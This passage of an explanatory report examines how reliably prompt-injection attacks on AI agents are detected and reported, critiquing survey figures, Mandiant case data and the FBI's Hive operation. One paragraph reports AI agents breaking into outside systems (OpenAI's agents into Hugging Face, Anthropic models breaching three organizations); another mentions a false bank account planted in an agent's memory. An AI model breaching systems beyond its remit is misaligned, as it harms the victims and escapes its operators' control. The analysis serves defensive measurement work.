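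The attribution of the 67% figure to CIS is unconfirmed. Center for Internet Security's *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026) introduces the report by explaining how the attacks work and what they can do, but doesn't mention the figure. Neither does the introduction to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*, which also covers the report. Kelly credits the report's figure for growth in attacks to "industry threat intelligence" from late 2025. If the 67% comes from the same source, CIS was repeating another organization's number, and it is unclear who measured it or how many attacks it covers.

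Even a well-documented figure of this kind can cover only attacks that somebody eventually found. Suppose investigators know of 100 successful injections, and companies took more than 72 hours to notice 67 of them. If nobody ever noticed another 900, the share not noticed within 72 hours would be 96.7% (967 of 1,000). The 67% would then be a minimum for all successful injections, assuming the 100 known cases were real and correctly dated.

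The figure can also get worse when detection improves. If the companies searched their old logs and found 100 of the missing injections, all more than three days old, the share of known injections that took more than three days to find would rise from 67% to 83.5% (167 of 200). A reader might conclude that the companies had become slower to notice attacks, when they had found twice as many.

### Investigators' case files

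A company that discovers a serious intrusion often hires specialists to investigate. The investigators' files can be more reliable than survey answers, because they are based on logs and machines instead of one manager's memory. The files also record who first noticed the intrusion, which is evidence of how often victims fail to notice one themselves.

*M-Trends 2026* (2026) summarizes more than 500,000 hours of investigations conducted in 2025 by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. The investigations cover intrusions into computer systems in general, not just attacks on AI agents.

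| Who first told the victim about the intrusion? | All cases | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own staff or systems | 52% | 41% |
| An outside organization | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

In almost half of the cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from someone else. Ransomware attackers have to announce themselves to get paid, but someone who uses an agent to steal files quietly has no reason to. Victims of these thefts would depend on their own staff or an outsider to discover them, such as a model vendor that finds the same malicious email in many customers' records.

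The 52% isn't the victims' detection rate, because the files leave out intrusions that nobody found. If there were as many of those as there were cases in the files, victims would have detected only 26% of all intrusions. Capture-recapture can't be applied to the two routes to discovery either, because it needs a count of the cases found by both victims and outsiders, and Mandiant's figures record only how each intrusion was first discovered.

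The median dwell time, which is the time between the start of an intrusion and its discovery, was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. According to a summary on longform.social, the median was 9 days when victims found the intrusion themselves and 25 days when someone outside told them. In the Zenity survey, 58% of respondents told the Cloud Security Alliance that detecting and responding to agent incidents took five hours or longer. The two sources cover different kinds of incident, and survey respondents can't include the time before discovery unless somebody has worked out when the attack began.

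The median could have risen from 11 days to 14 without companies getting worse at detection. Mandiant distinguishes criminals who want a quick result from spies who try to stay hidden for as long as possible. A year with more espionage cases would have a longer median even if companies found each type of intrusion as quickly as before. Missing logs can instead shorten the median. In the invoice example, the oldest surviving log was from 24 March, so an investigator could easily date the attack more than two months too late.

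All these figures depend on which companies hire investigators. A company usually does so only when it has found or suspects an intrusion that seems serious enough to justify the cost. Small businesses that can't afford the fees and large ones that investigate their own incidents are less likely to appear. In 2025, Mandiant investigated more cases in the technology sector than in finance, the reverse of the two previous years. Attackers may have targeted technology companies more often, or more of those companies may have hired Mandiant.

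For attacks on agents, this selection could be even stronger. A company calls for help when it loses its customer database, but may just change the agent's settings when it finds one leaked email. The files would still be valuable for studying how attacks work and how victims discover them, but would make the typical attack look more serious than it is.

### What police found inside Hive

Criminals sometimes keep the best list of their victims. IAPP's *Ransomware group's servers seized by FBI, European partners* (2023) reports that the ransomware group Hive had attacked more than 1,500 victims worldwide since June 2021. The FBI secretly got into Hive's systems in 2022, with help from German and Dutch police. ITPro's *US government offers $10 million reward* reports that the FBI gave victims more than 1,000 decryption keys, which saved them about $130 million in ransoms.

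Access to Hive's systems also let the police see victims who had never contacted them. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, estimated that only 20% of Hive's victims had reported the attack to law enforcement during the seven-month operation (Axios, *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks*, 2023). Most of the victims were US schools, hospitals and other important services, which many people would expect to report attacks more often than private companies do.

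Accounts differ on whom the estimate covers. IAPP describes the 20% as a share of the victims the FBI had observed. Kochman (2023), in *Ransomware Takedown Adds Fuel To Gov't Disclosure Push*, applies it to victims "across the globe" and to reports to government authorities. If the estimate covered all 1,500 victims, about 300 had reported, and fewer if it covered only those attacked during the operation. The 20% is also a round number from a press conference, not a published study. Some victims abroad may have reported to their own police without the FBI hearing of it, which would make the true share higher.

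Despite these problems, the estimate is valuable because its list of victims didn't depend on whether anyone was willing to report an attack or answer a survey. Hive's own systems would also have been a better source than the public leak pages that Meurs and colleagues used, since those pages name only victims who refuse to pay. Criminals may exaggerate in public, but they need fairly accurate private records to collect ransoms.

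The 20% figure measures reporting, not detection, since ransomware victims almost always know they were attacked. It also covers only one group and one type of crime. Companies that discover a quiet theft carried out through an AI agent might report it much less often.

None of the catalogues, scans and studies described so far contains a comparable record for attacks on agents. The closest examples are records of attacks by agents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, their transcripts and message board were the attackers' records. Anthropic searched its models' transcripts and found three organizations that the models had breached. Both companies had these records because they ran the agents themselves, but criminals who attack other people's agents won't hand over their records.

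Police could still seize a server that receives data stolen from agents. One group was behind more than half of the malicious activity in a large study of agent skills, so a single seizure might reveal many victims. Investigators could ask each victim whether it already knew of the theft and, if so, whom it had told. Suppose the server held data from 400 companies, of which 80 had known and 24 of those had told a regulator. The detection rate would be 20%, and the reporting rate among companies that knew would be 30%, both measured on real attacks.

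Those rates would apply only to that group's methods. Companies might claim to have known about a theft they had missed, so the investigators would have to ask for a dated alert or internal message as proof. The server's records also wouldn't show compromises in which no data reached the attacker, such as a false bank account stored in an agent's memory but not yet used.
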